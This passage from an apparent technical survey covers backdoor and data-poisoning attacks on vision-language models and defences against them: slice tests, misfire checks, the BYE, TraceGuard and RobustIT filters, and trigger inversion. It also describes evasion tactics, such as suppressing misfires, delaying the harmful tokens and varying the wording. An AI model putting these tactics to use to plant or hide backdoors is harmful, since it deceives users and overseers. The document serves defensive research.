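| 1% | 0.75 points | 0.10 points |
| 5% | 3.75 points | 0.50 points |

A test with 5,000 questions would include ten about the rarest subject, and the model would lose seven or eight correct answers. Those losses would be too few to notice among the hundreds of answers that usually change between two fine-tuned models. If 10.5% of answers change, as in the earlier illustration, detecting this drop of 0.15 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 290,000 questions.

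A slice test avoids the problem by scoring only the questions about one subject. On 100 questions about check-engine lights, a clean model might get 75 right and a completely corrupted one might get none. The error bars are wide on such a small slice, so the test detects severe faults more reliably than a loss of a few points.

The questions in a slice should be open-ended. If a poisoned model identifies Trump as Biden, a multiple-choice question about a photograph of Trump reveals the error only if Biden is among the options, and a yes-or-no question about whether the picture contains a man would not reveal it. To detect slanted descriptions, the evaluator also has to ask for a judgement, such as whether the food in a picture is healthy, and compare the share of favourable answers with the clean model's.

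### Misfires near the trigger

A backdoor can also harm users who come close to its trigger by accident. One test image for BadSem, the mismatch attack by Zhong and colleagues, shows a cat wearing a green tie. Both the clean and the backdoored model answered "green" when asked the colour of the cat's tie. When asked about the dog's tie, the clean model still answered "green", but the backdoored one answered "bomb".

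The attack should not activate when the question fits the image, even if the question mentions a colour or object that the attacker used. Zhong and colleagues tested this with questions about colours and objects that were in the image. They made the poisoned training examples by rewording the question or editing the image, with a poisoning rate of 2%.

Object triggers caused little harm. In 15 of 16 comparisons, accuracy on these questions fell by less than a point or rose slightly. The exception was a fall of 1.4 points, and false activation never exceeded 1.11%. Colour triggers were less precise, with falls of more than 2 points in 4 of 16 comparisons. Most of the large falls came from edited images, for which the results were as follows:

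| Model | VQAv2 accuracy, clean to poisoned | False activation (%) | GQA accuracy, clean to poisoned | False activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 68.47 to 67.07 | 1.67 | 76.93 to 76.60 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.20 to 57.80 | 6.80 | 76.87 to 75.00 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 68.00 to 65.60 | 2.13 | 80.20 to 76.87 | 3.93 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.33 to 70.33 | 1.07 | 81.80 to 79.87 | 2.20 |

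The worst case was LLaVA on VQAv2, where the model gave the attacker's answer to about 102 ordinary questions about colour (6.80% of 1,500). The clean model got 62.2% right, so if the misfires were spread randomly across the questions, they would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, nearly all of the 4.4-point loss. The model therefore hadn't become much worse at recognising colours, and a repair that stopped the misfires might restore most of the lost accuracy.

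The overall score can understate damage to one type of question. One Qwen2-VL-7B model, trained on 3,000 clean examples at a 5% poisoning rate, scored 0.85 points below the clean model on VQAv2 overall but 3.7 points below it on colour questions. The clean model was trained on 5,000 examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but that difference doesn't obviously explain why the drop was so much larger on colour questions.

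An attacker can make these misfires rarer by adding correctly answered questions about the same colours to the training data. In a test at 3% poisoning, this reduced LLaVA's false activation rate from over 4% to under 0.5%, while the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time. Misfires are therefore useful evidence of a backdoor, but their absence does little to rule out a carefully built one.

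Ordinary users will sometimes supply the actual trigger by mistake. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind people who name the wrong colour, and blurry photographs in which a laptop looks like a tablet. Benchmarks rarely test such mistakes because most of their questions fit the images. An evaluator can test them by changing one colour or object in each question and checking whether the suspect model responds as sensibly as a clean one.

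### Safety behaviour without a trigger

Captioning and question-answering scores don't show how a model handles harmful requests. The rare-word attack in *BackdoorVLM* wasn't the only one to cut LLaVA's jailbreak rate without a trigger from 35.6% to 0.0%. Seven of the ten jailbreak attacks had this result, and an eighth left the rate at 0.3%. The other two had weak triggers, and their results suggest how the change comes about:

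| Trigger, at 1% poisoning | LLaVA, no trigger (%) | LLaVA, with trigger (%) | Qwen2.5-VL, no trigger (%) | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.6 | – | 7.5 | – |
| One rare word | 0.0 | 99.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Blended picture | 0.0 | 95.4 | 5.6 | 69.0 |
| Small image patch | 26.1 | 32.3 | 15.4 | 37.2 |
| Faint wave pattern | 28.2 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 34.6 |

The refusals that *BackdoorVLM* added to the training data probably explain both outcomes. A model that can detect the trigger learns to refuse almost all harmful requests unless the trigger is present. A model that can't detect it reliably gets contradictory training on much the same requests, so it obeys some of them with or without the trigger.

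Results at a higher poisoning rate fit this explanation. At 5%, LLaVA learned the patch trigger, which worked at least 97% of the time. The rate without the trigger fell below 0.5%, though the extra refusals in the training data could also have contributed to this.

Safety can change in either direction, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-VL, the patch roughly doubled the rate without a trigger, from 7.5% to 15.4%, so although the attack mostly failed, it left the model less safe for everyone. LLaVA's rate fell to 0.0%, which a customer could easily mistake for good safety training by the supplier.

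The 0.0% figure should also be read with some caution, because the criterion covers only the opening phrase of a response. A response could open with an apology and still give dangerous instructions. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also start refusing harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to store bleach safely. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such questions, so an evaluator needs both a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones on sensitive topics. Legitimate fine-tuning can also change how often a model refuses, so a matched clean model should answer both sets for comparison.

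### Private records that the model can repeat

Some poisoning makes a model leak other people's training data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) targeted 100 medical forms in a fine-tuning set of about 200,000 examples. The forms contained social security, credit card or phone numbers. The attacker knew the format of the records but not the numbers in them, and could only add data.

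Without poisoning, the extraction rate was 1% to 7%. Afterwards it reached 91% to 98%, depending on the model. These percentages count the secrets to which the model assigned a probability above 10% when given the form and a question. An attacker who samples ten answers would then recover the secret with a probability of at least $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. With a stricter threshold, fewer secrets count as extracted:

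| Model | Secrets with probability above 10% | Secrets with probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-4B | 91% | 83% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98% | 90% |

Al Mamun and colleagues report that the VLMs' validation accuracy was unchanged, but they don't give the figures. Their results for text-only models are more detailed and a little less reassuring. Llama 2 7B averaged 61.8% over six benchmarks without poisoning and 59.8% with it, and its score on a set of school science questions fell from 47.4% to 43.2%. The paper calls this comparable performance. The leak is still much larger than those averages would suggest.

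Accuracy is a poor measure of this harm because a leaked number counts as a correct answer. Whoever runs the fine-tuning can test for leaks by inserting invented records into the training data, in the same format as the real ones. After training, they compare the probability the model assigns to each inserted number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 random numbers of the same kind. Without memorisation, the inserted number would rank first for about one in 1,000 records. If it ranks first for many records, and a matched clean model doesn't show the same pattern, the training data probably contained something that increased memorisation. The test works only if the invented records resemble the ones the attacker targeted.

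### A procedure for finding hidden damage

These tests can come after the ordinary benchmarks. They work best with a matched clean model for comparison, or the closest available reference if there isn't one.

1. **Test the version that people will use.** Some backdoors become active only after someone compresses the model's processing for deployment, as *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* demonstrates, so the tests need to run on the deployed version with its actual settings.

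2. **Build slices for subjects that matter.** An evaluator can start with subjects on which a wrong answer would benefit someone or cause harm, such as public figures, brands, medicines and warning signs. About 100 open questions per subject, with new photographs and varied wording, should reveal a severe fault.

3. **Add near-trigger controls.** These include questions with one wrong colour or object, images with harmless stickers or logos, and text with unusual words. If investigators suspect a particular trigger, they should also test its parts and things that merely resemble it. If 600 such inputs produce no misfires, the true rate for inputs of that kind is probably below 0.5%, since a rate of 0.5% would produce none only about 5% of the time.

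4. **Measure refusals in both directions.** The evaluator runs harmful requests and harmless requests on similar topics through both models, then records how often each one complies. Someone should read the full responses, or check a sample of an automatic judge's decisions.

5. **Compare outputs on a large pool of ordinary images.** This step can find subjects that nobody thought to list, and it needs no correct answers. Both models describe the same images, and a program groups their disagreements by what the reference model saw.

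For example, suppose the pool has 100,000 images and the two models normally disagree about 10% of them. If a subject appears in 0.2% of the images, or 200, the models would normally disagree about roughly 20 of those. If the suspect model is always wrong about that subject, they will disagree about nearly all 200. The extra 180 disagreements would hardly change the total of roughly 10,000, but they stand out once the program groups disagreements by subject. Counting unusual words and phrases in the suspect model's outputs can also reveal planted text, such as the same odd word in answers about unrelated photographs.

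The pool still has to contain the affected subject, and the models have to describe it in enough detail for the error to appear. Otherwise, inspecting the model's internals may be the only way to find the fault. When a subject stands out, the evaluator should retest it on 100 or more new images, because a search through hundreds of subjects will usually turn up a few large differences by chance.

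## Filtering poisoned training data and training to resist it

A company that holds its own fine-tuning data can try to prevent a backdoor by removing suspicious examples or by training in a way that makes triggers hard to learn. Both can reduce clean utility, because filters discard some good examples and robust training interferes with what the model learns from the clean examples. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training-time defences need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal values. A company that fine-tunes an open model has this access, but a customer of a fine-tuning service usually doesn't.

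### Filters built for classifiers

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, look for poisoned examples in the internal representations of a classifier trained on the suspect data. Suppose an attacker has added a patch to pictures of dogs and labelled them "cat". The classifier then recognises real cats by their features and the dogs by their patch, so the examples labelled "cat" form two groups in its internal representations. Activation clustering splits the last hidden layer's values for the examples with each label into two clusters and flags a cluster that is unusually small.

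Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ along which the examples with one label vary most. It then gives each example the score

$$s_i = \bigl((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the example's representation and $\bar r$ is the average for that label. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

Both methods depend on labels, and a VLM's training data has none. Nearly every caption is different, so no large group of examples shares an answer and should look alike. If the defender pools all the examples instead, the main direction of variation may separate captions from short answers rather than poisoned examples from clean ones. Examples answered with a fixed refusal could still stand out as a group. Concept substitution is harder to find this way because it changes one word in a sentence that otherwise depends on the image.

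Clustering also needs enough examples of each kind, so it can fail at extreme poisoning rates, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradSentry*. Their filter, for text-only models, scores each example separately by how evenly its training gradient spreads over different directions. They found that gradients spread more evenly for poisoned examples than for clean ones.

### BYE and attention collapse

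Rong and colleagues replaced the missing labels with a signal from the model's attention. They noticed that when an image contains a patch trigger, a model fine-tuned on the poisoned data concentrates its attention on the patch and neglects the rest of the picture. They call this attention collapse. Their filter, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), uses it as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model once on all the data, including any poison.
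2. Run this model on every training example. In each layer, record the attention from the position that produces the first output token to each image token, averaged over the attention heads.
3. Compute the visual attention entropy for each layer.
4. For each layer, fit two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the entropies of all the examples.
5. Keep only the layers in which the two distributions are well separated.
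6. Average each example's entropy over those layers, and fit two Gaussians to the averages.
7. Discard the examples in the low-entropy group and fine-tune the original model again on the rest.

The entropy in layer $l$ is

$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat A^{(l)}_t \ln \hat A^{(l)}_t,$$

where $\hat A^{(l)}_t$ is the share of the attention that goes to image token $t$, out of $T$ tokens. If LLaVA-1.5 attends equally to all 576 of its image tokens, the entropy is $\ln 576$, or about 6.36.

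The trigger in the main experiments was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides 1/16 as long as the image's shorter side. In a square image, it touches four of LLaVA's patches. If those four tokens share 90% of the attention equally and the other 572 share the remaining 10%, the entropy is

$$-0.9\ln(0.225) - 0.1\ln(0.1/572) \approx 2.21.$$

That is the same entropy as perfectly even attention over about nine tokens.

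To decide whether a layer is useful, BYE compares the means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ of the two fitted Gaussians:

$$\text{BSI}^{(l)} = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

BYE keeps layers with a bimodal separation index (BSI) of at least 2.0. For example, it would keep a layer with means of 5.2 and 3.6 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, which give an index of 2.5.

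The filter's precision depends heavily on the threshold used to select layers. On ScienceQA, 98.8% of the discarded examples were poisoned at a threshold of 2.0, but fewer than half were when every layer was used. At 3.0, no layer qualified. Rong and colleagues could compare thresholds because they knew which examples they had poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know this and would have to trust that 2.0 also suits a different model and dataset.

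### BYE's results at 10% poisoning

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA. They poisoned 10% of each training set and gave all the poisoned examples the same response. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE discarded, and precision is the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. The last two columns compare training on all the data with training on the data left after filtering. Clean scores are CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the other tasks.

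| Model and task | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | ASR (%) | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 to 0.1 | 91.7 to 89.6 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 86.4 | 99.9 | 87.9 to 0.0 | 80.5 to 83.4 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 80.3 | 95.8 | 82.8 to 1.4 | 71.0 to 70.6 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 to 0.0 | 72.0 to 72.8 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.9 | 92.4 | 97.1 to 9.0 | 91.5 to 92.1 |
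| InternVL, IconQA | 91.0 | 98.9 | 92.1 to 6.9 | 90.0 to 90.0 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 82.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 to 12.4 | 48.6 to 47.2 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.8 to 7.2 | 65.2 to 66.1 |

A filter can stop most of an attack without catching every poisoned example. On Flickr30k, BYE missed about 197 of the 1,000 poisoned examples in LLaVA's training data, yet the attack almost disappeared. The missed examples made up about 2% of the remaining data, which may be too little for a model to learn to respond to a small patch. The InternVL results are harder to explain, because on RSVQA the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time even though BYE missed only about two poisoned examples in 1,000.

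BYE discarded very few clean examples. Its precision and recall imply a loss of about seven out of roughly 5,600 for LLaVA on ScienceQA, which is unlikely to have caused the 2.1-point fall in accuracy. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely cause, especially as discarding a random 20% of the data produced a similar fall of 2.2 points. All these clean scores are compared with the poisoned model's. Training a matched clean model on the 90% of examples that Rong and colleagues had not poisoned would have shown how much of the possible clean performance BYE recovered.

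Discarding even a few examples can matter if they concern the same subject. A clean photograph of a dashboard could produce low entropy because one small warning light determines the answer. If BYE discarded most of these photographs, the model might become worse at recognising warning lights. The defender can check for this by sorting the discarded examples by subject.

The second round of training roughly doubles the fine-tuning time. Screening adds to this. In later tests, BYE and a similar filter called TCAP took between 1.9 and 2.3 seconds per example, so 10,000 examples would take five to six hours if processed one at a time. The defender also has to delete the model from the first round, since it probably contains the backdoor.

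### Triggers that don't concentrate attention

BYE depends on the trigger drawing attention to a small part of the image. Rong and colleagues tried to weaken this signal by spreading several patches over each image. BYE then found 88.6% of the poisoned examples, and ASR after retraining was 1.2%. But precision fell to 78.8%, so it also discarded about 148, or 2.6%, of the clean examples. A checkerboard patch had a similar effect on precision. Both triggers are still local patterns in the image, whereas a text trigger adds no patch to draw the model's attention.

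Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, tested BYE on a wider range of triggers with Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5. The visual triggers were a patch, a blended picture and a slight warping of the image. The text triggers were a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. The dual triggers needed both an image pattern and a text pattern. TCAP, the other filter in the comparison, looks at how attention divides between the system text, the image and the user's question. EVO-Detect is the method that Huang and colleagues propose. The results are averages over four datasets and both models:

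| Filter | ASR, visual (%) | ASR, text (%) | ASR, dual (%) | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

BYE's weakness on text triggers is expected from its design, but its weakness on patches is more surprising. With a patch trigger and InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA, Huang and colleagues found that BYE left an ASR of 83.5% and a clean score of 55.6%, while Rong and colleagues reported an ASR of 9.0% and a clean score of 92.1% for the same model family and dataset. Huang and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The two studies may have used different patches, poisoning rates or BYE settings.

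The clean scores in this re-test may also deserve less weight, because some of the test sets may have been tiny. Many of the ScienceQA scores are multiples of a ninth or a tenth, and 88.9%, or eight ninths, appears nine times among 72 clean scores. This would be unlikely with thousands of test questions.

EVO-Detect follows the model over the first five output tokens. At each one, it measures the attention on the image and compares the model's predictions with and without each type of input. For the image-only version, the difference is

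$$\ell^{\text{img}}_t = \text{JS}\bigl(p^{\text{full}}_t,\, p^{\text{img}}_t\bigr),$$

where $p^{\text{full}}_t$ and $p^{\text{img}}_t$ are the probabilities for token $t$ given the full input and the image alone, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. If a fixed refusal stays just as likely after the image is gone, something in the text is probably causing it. EVO-Detect compares these measurements with those for 64 trusted clean examples, and with harmless but unusual inputs such as noisy images, so that it doesn't mistake every difficult example for poison.

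This method takes about 4 seconds per example, roughly twice as long as BYE. An attacker can also delay the harmful part of the response. When a dual trigger took effect seven tokens late, 43.3% of attacks still succeeded after filtering. Checking 12 tokens instead of five reduced this to 3.3%, but the defender has to guess how many tokens to check.

Semantic triggers could be even harder for BYE to detect. If the trigger is an ordinary object, it is normal for a model to attend to it. BadSem's trigger, a mismatch between question and image, may direct attention to exactly the right part of the image.

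At low poisoning rates, the filter may discard mostly clean examples. At a rate of 1%, 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned. If 500 clean images also have naturally low entropy, the second Gaussian may describe mostly those, and only about 17% of the discarded examples would be poisoned. Rong and colleagues suggest that fitting Gaussians should help at low rates, but their experiments all use 10%. Fitting Gaussians could also do harm when no examples are poisoned, because it splits the data into two groups whenever some layer passes the threshold.

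### Filtering before any training

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid the first round of fine-tuning. Their filter converts every image and text into a vector with CLIP, a public pair of encoders, and looks for relationships that an effective attack would probably create. One of its measurements, neighbour support, finds the $k$ examples with the most similar images and asks whether their texts are similar too:

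$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)} u_i\cdot u_j.$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of image neighbours of example $i$, and $u_i$ is the vector for that example's text. For instance, the images nearest to Shadowcast's altered pictures of Joe Biden might have captions about Donald Trump, which would give the Biden captions low support.

Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or a phrase whose removal makes a text fit its image neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks the examples in several ways and finds those near the top of several rankings. It chooses how many to discard, so the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate.

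Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Nine of these attacks targeted VLM fine-tuning:

| Attack | Poisoned examples removed (%) | Clean examples removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| MP-Nav | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| BadMLLM | 99.5 | 16.2 |
| VL-Trojan | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| TrojVLM | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| BadSem | 99.2 | 5.3 |
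| TokenSwap | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| CBV | 90.0 | 5.8 |

These results include semantic attacks such as BadSem, which BYE would probably find difficult. But an attack can still work after most of the poison is removed. For ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on image-text encoders, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate test of this failure, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found left an attack success rate of 79.0%, while removing every poisoned example left 1.6%.

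The number of discarded examples doesn't reliably predict how filtering affects clean performance. With MP-Nav, an attack that poisons VLM fine-tuning data, filtering with TraceGuard reduced the clean score from 88.3 to 74.2. Li and colleagues also tested an ideal filter that knew which examples were poisoned and removed the same total number. The clean score then fell to 71.2, so poor selection by TraceGuard doesn't explain the drop. The poisoned examples may have improved performance on the clean test, in which case the undefended score was a misleading target.

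TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% when the poison-free data came from a mixture of sources. It found none of the poison from BadCLIP++, another attack on image-text encoders, at any of the four poisoning rates tested below 5%. An attacker who knew the method could sometimes evade it by varying the wording. In one case, using two alternative phrases cut the share of poison removed to 12.7%, although the attack then succeeded only 16.5% of the time.

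### Training that resists a trigger

Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 method for image classifiers, keeps the suspicious examples and uses them to weaken the backdoor. It relies on the observation that a model often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because a trigger is easier to recognise than a cat. Early in training, it minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\bigr],$$

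where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\gamma$ is a chosen floor. Once an example's loss falls below the floor, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples tend to stay near the floor, while poisoned ones still dip below it. The method sets aside a small share of examples with the lowest losses, then continues to train normally on the rest while deliberately raising the loss on the isolated ones.

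This signal is less reliable for a VLM because answers such as "yes" or "two" are also easy to learn, so the isolated group could contain many ordinary questions. Raising the loss on those questions would damage the model's ability to answer them.

RobustIT, by Xun and colleagues, doesn't try to identify poisoned examples. It trains only the connector and the layers that convert between words and vectors, and adds two protections. One makes the model process slightly altered inputs in nearly the same way as the originals:

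$$L_{\text{imc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H(x) - H(A^v(x))\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert E(t) - E(A^t(t))\rVert^2.$$

Here $H$ is the connector's output for image $x$, and $E$ is the vector representation of text $t$. The function $A^v$ changes the image's colours or flips it horizontally, while $A^t$ drops words or replaces them with synonyms. The idea is that a trigger depends on an exact pattern, so making a model ignore such changes should make the trigger harder to learn. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\alpha L_{\text{imc}}$, with $\alpha = 2$.

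The other protection switches off connector channels with unusually large activations. It keeps a running average of each channel's activation and switches off the half with the largest averages, whether or not the data contains poison. If four channels average 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, it switches off the last two. The 3.0 might come from a trigger, but the channel at 0.6 is harmless.

Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT on Otter with 1% poisoning. On Flickr30k, the attack success rate fell from 90.6% to 0.8% for a blended picture, from 99.0% to 0.1% for TrojVQA, and from 97.2% to 3.4% for VL-Trojan. They claim a reduction of over 99%, but the reduction for VL-Trojan was 96.5%. On COCO, most attacks ended at about 0.9%, but a model trained on clean data already had a rate of about 1%, so these successes are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

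In these tests, the defence increased training time by 14%, from 1,206 to 1,373 seconds. On both datasets, the defended models usually scored at least as well on captions as undefended models trained on the same poisoned data. However, RobustIT trained on clean data had a SPICE score of 19.4 on Flickr30k, while the seven defended models trained on poisoned data scored between 15.7 and 17.0. The poison may still have reduced caption quality even though the triggers no longer worked, but all seven comparisons rely on a single clean run.

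The settings may need careful tuning. On COCO, CIDEr was 66.0 with $\alpha = 1$, 74.4 with $\alpha = 2$ and 66.1 with $\alpha = 3$. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, RobustIT reduced MP-Nav's success by 94.3 percentage points, about as much as TraceGuard did, but it lowered clean performance by 36.8 points, compared with TraceGuard's 14.2. RobustIT's own tests cover only captions. Teaching a connector to ignore horizontal flips could make a model worse at telling left from right or reading text, and captioning scores would barely reflect this.

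### The patch-based cross-view method

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, start from a different property of backdoors. A fixed malicious response should stay almost exactly the same after a small change to the image, while a normal caption might change a little. Their method makes a second view of each training image by masking, shuffling or replacing a random area that covers 1% to 5% of it. Training then minimises

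$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cv-dis}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ent}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. $L_{\text{patch}}$ is the squared distance between the model's internal features for the two views, so it discourages dependence on one small area. The central term is

$$L_{\text{cv-dis}} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(b,t)\in\Omega} \cos\bigl(p_{b,t},\,\tilde p_{b,t}\bigr),$$

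where $p_{b,t}$ and $\tilde p_{b,t}$ are the probabilities for token $t$ of response $b$ in the two views, and $\Omega$ is the set of all response tokens. It penalises outputs that stay the same. $L_{\text{ent}}$ penalises a token's probability distribution if its entropy $H_{b,t}$ falls below a floor $H_0$, by the amount $\max(0, H_0 - H_{b,t})$. This is meant to stop the model from becoming overconfident.

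The central term could hurt clean performance by penalising correct answers. Suppose the next word is "car", "vehicle" or "truck", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one view and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the other. The cosine similarity between the two distributions is 0.91. It is almost 1 for a backdoored model that is 99% certain of "banana" in both views, but also for a model that is rightly 99% certain that a car is red. The loss therefore penalises the correct answer as much as the malicious one, and the entropy term adds a further penalty for confidence. Short factual answers are probably at greater risk than captions, but the published scores are all for captioning.

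At 5% poisoning, the method only partly stopped the attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM:

| Attack on COCO | ASR without defence (%) | ASR with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 98.9 | 48.7 |
| Blended | 98.5 | 58.6 |
| LowFrequency | 98.9 | 38.7 |
| WaNet (warping) | 96.7 | 45.8 |
| InputAware | 98.1 | 27.1 |
| DualKey | 98.9 | 30.7 |

Even in the best case, more than a quarter of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's word. Each part of the loss helped somewhat. Against the patch trigger, the ASR was 65.6% with $L_{\text{patch}}$ alone, 53.7% after adding $L_{\text{cv-dis}}$, and 48.7% with the full method.

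Without an attack, the defence lowered CIDEr on COCO from 98.9 to 89.4, BLEU-4 on COCO from 25.8 to 23.9, and CIDEr on Flickr30k from 86.6 to 78.5. This loss is many times larger than the loss that working backdoors usually cause, although Fang and colleagues call it limited. They also report that the defence raised CIDEr from 1.5 to 45.5 for models with the patch attack. It is unclear whether this is a gain in clean utility, because they describe the test images as clean in one place and suggest in another that the scores reflect triggered inputs. Processing two views of each image roughly doubles the training computation.

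### Choosing between the options

The figures below come from different models and attacks, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-offs.

| Method | What the defender needs | Extra cost | Effect on clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYE | The data and the fine-tuned model's attention weights | A second fine-tuning and about 2 seconds per example | From −2.1 to +2.9 points in its own tests; −4.9 on average in the re-test |
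| EVO-Detect | As for BYE, plus output probabilities, 64 trusted examples and some harmless unusual inputs | A second fine-tuning and about 4 seconds per example | −0.5 points on average |
| TraceGuard | The data and public encoders | No extra fine-tuning | −14.2 points for MP-Nav; discards 5% to 20% of poison-free data |
| RobustIT | Control over training | 14% more training time | Usually small gains in its own tests; −36.8 points for MP-Nav |
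| Patch-based cross-view method | Control over training | About twice the training computation | −8 to −10 CIDEr points |

TraceGuard is a reasonable first step for a company with no trusted examples, since it runs before training and covers many kinds of attack. If the company can check 64 examples by hand, EVO-Detect is worth adding for text and dual triggers. BYE makes more sense when patches are the main concern, but the results conflict, so the company should test it first. To test a filter, the company can poison a copy of its data with its own harmless phrase and patch, then measure how many of those examples the filter finds at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. RobustIT adds little enough overhead to try on the filtered data, provided that the company compares it with ordinary training on a wide set of benchmarks. The patch-based method is hard to recommend because it currently reduces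 performance on clean inputs too much.

Someone should read a sample of the flagged examples before discarding any. If many of them share an odd response, the filter has probably found an attack. If most are unusual but correct, such as rare warning lights or blurred photographs, removing them would harm the model more than removing ordinary examples. The company can also train a control model after removing the same number of examples at random. When Li and colleagues ran this test with BadCLIP++, the ASR was above 87% after random removal and about 4% with TraceGuard.

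## Checking a finished model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished VLM has its weights but not its training data, so they can't use filtering or robust training. They can only inspect the model itself, which several scanners automate. Most were built for image classifiers or text-only models, and there is still little evidence on how well they work on VLMs.

### Why benchmark scores can't settle the question

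Clean benchmark scores can't show whether a model contains a backdoor, because a working backdoor hardly changes them and poor training can lower them without an attacker. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. LLaVA-1.5's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ possible three-token sequences. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 1,000 years, and the trigger might be a pattern in the image instead.

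Evidence from inside the model is more promising, because the weights must encode the backdoor, which may leave traces even when the trigger is absent. The easiest check is to compare any supposedly frozen weights with the official release, but a match would not rule out a backdoor in the trained parts.

TrojAI, a research program run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, compared ways to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it usually needs known clean and backdoored models to learn from, and its accuracy drops sharply on large, complex models. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably the program's most successful approach.

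### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, assumes that a backdoor lets a small change to any image produce one particular label. Getting a clean road-sign classifier to label every sign "stop" should require a large change to each image. If adding a small sticker is enough, someone may have planted a backdoor.

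For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\bigr) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask determines which pixels of image $x$ the pattern replaces. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ outputs label $t$, and the last term rewards small masks. The method then checks whether any label needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the median mask covers 120 pixels, with a median absolute deviation of 15. A label that needs only 15 pixels has an anomaly index of

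$$\frac{120-15}{1.4826\times 15} \approx 4.7,$$

well above the usual limit of 2. (The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation.)

Searching separately for each label is slow. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours on one object-detection model, when TrojAI's time limit was 10 minutes. Later methods spend most of their time on the most promising labels. In TrojAI's image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, a team from Purdue University reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90 to 0.92. AUC is the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

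Clean models cause false alarms because they can contain natural triggers, strong features that switch one label to another even though nobody planted them. Trigger inversion also assumes that the planted trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that defeats gradient-based inversion by making the model respond less abruptly around triggered inputs.

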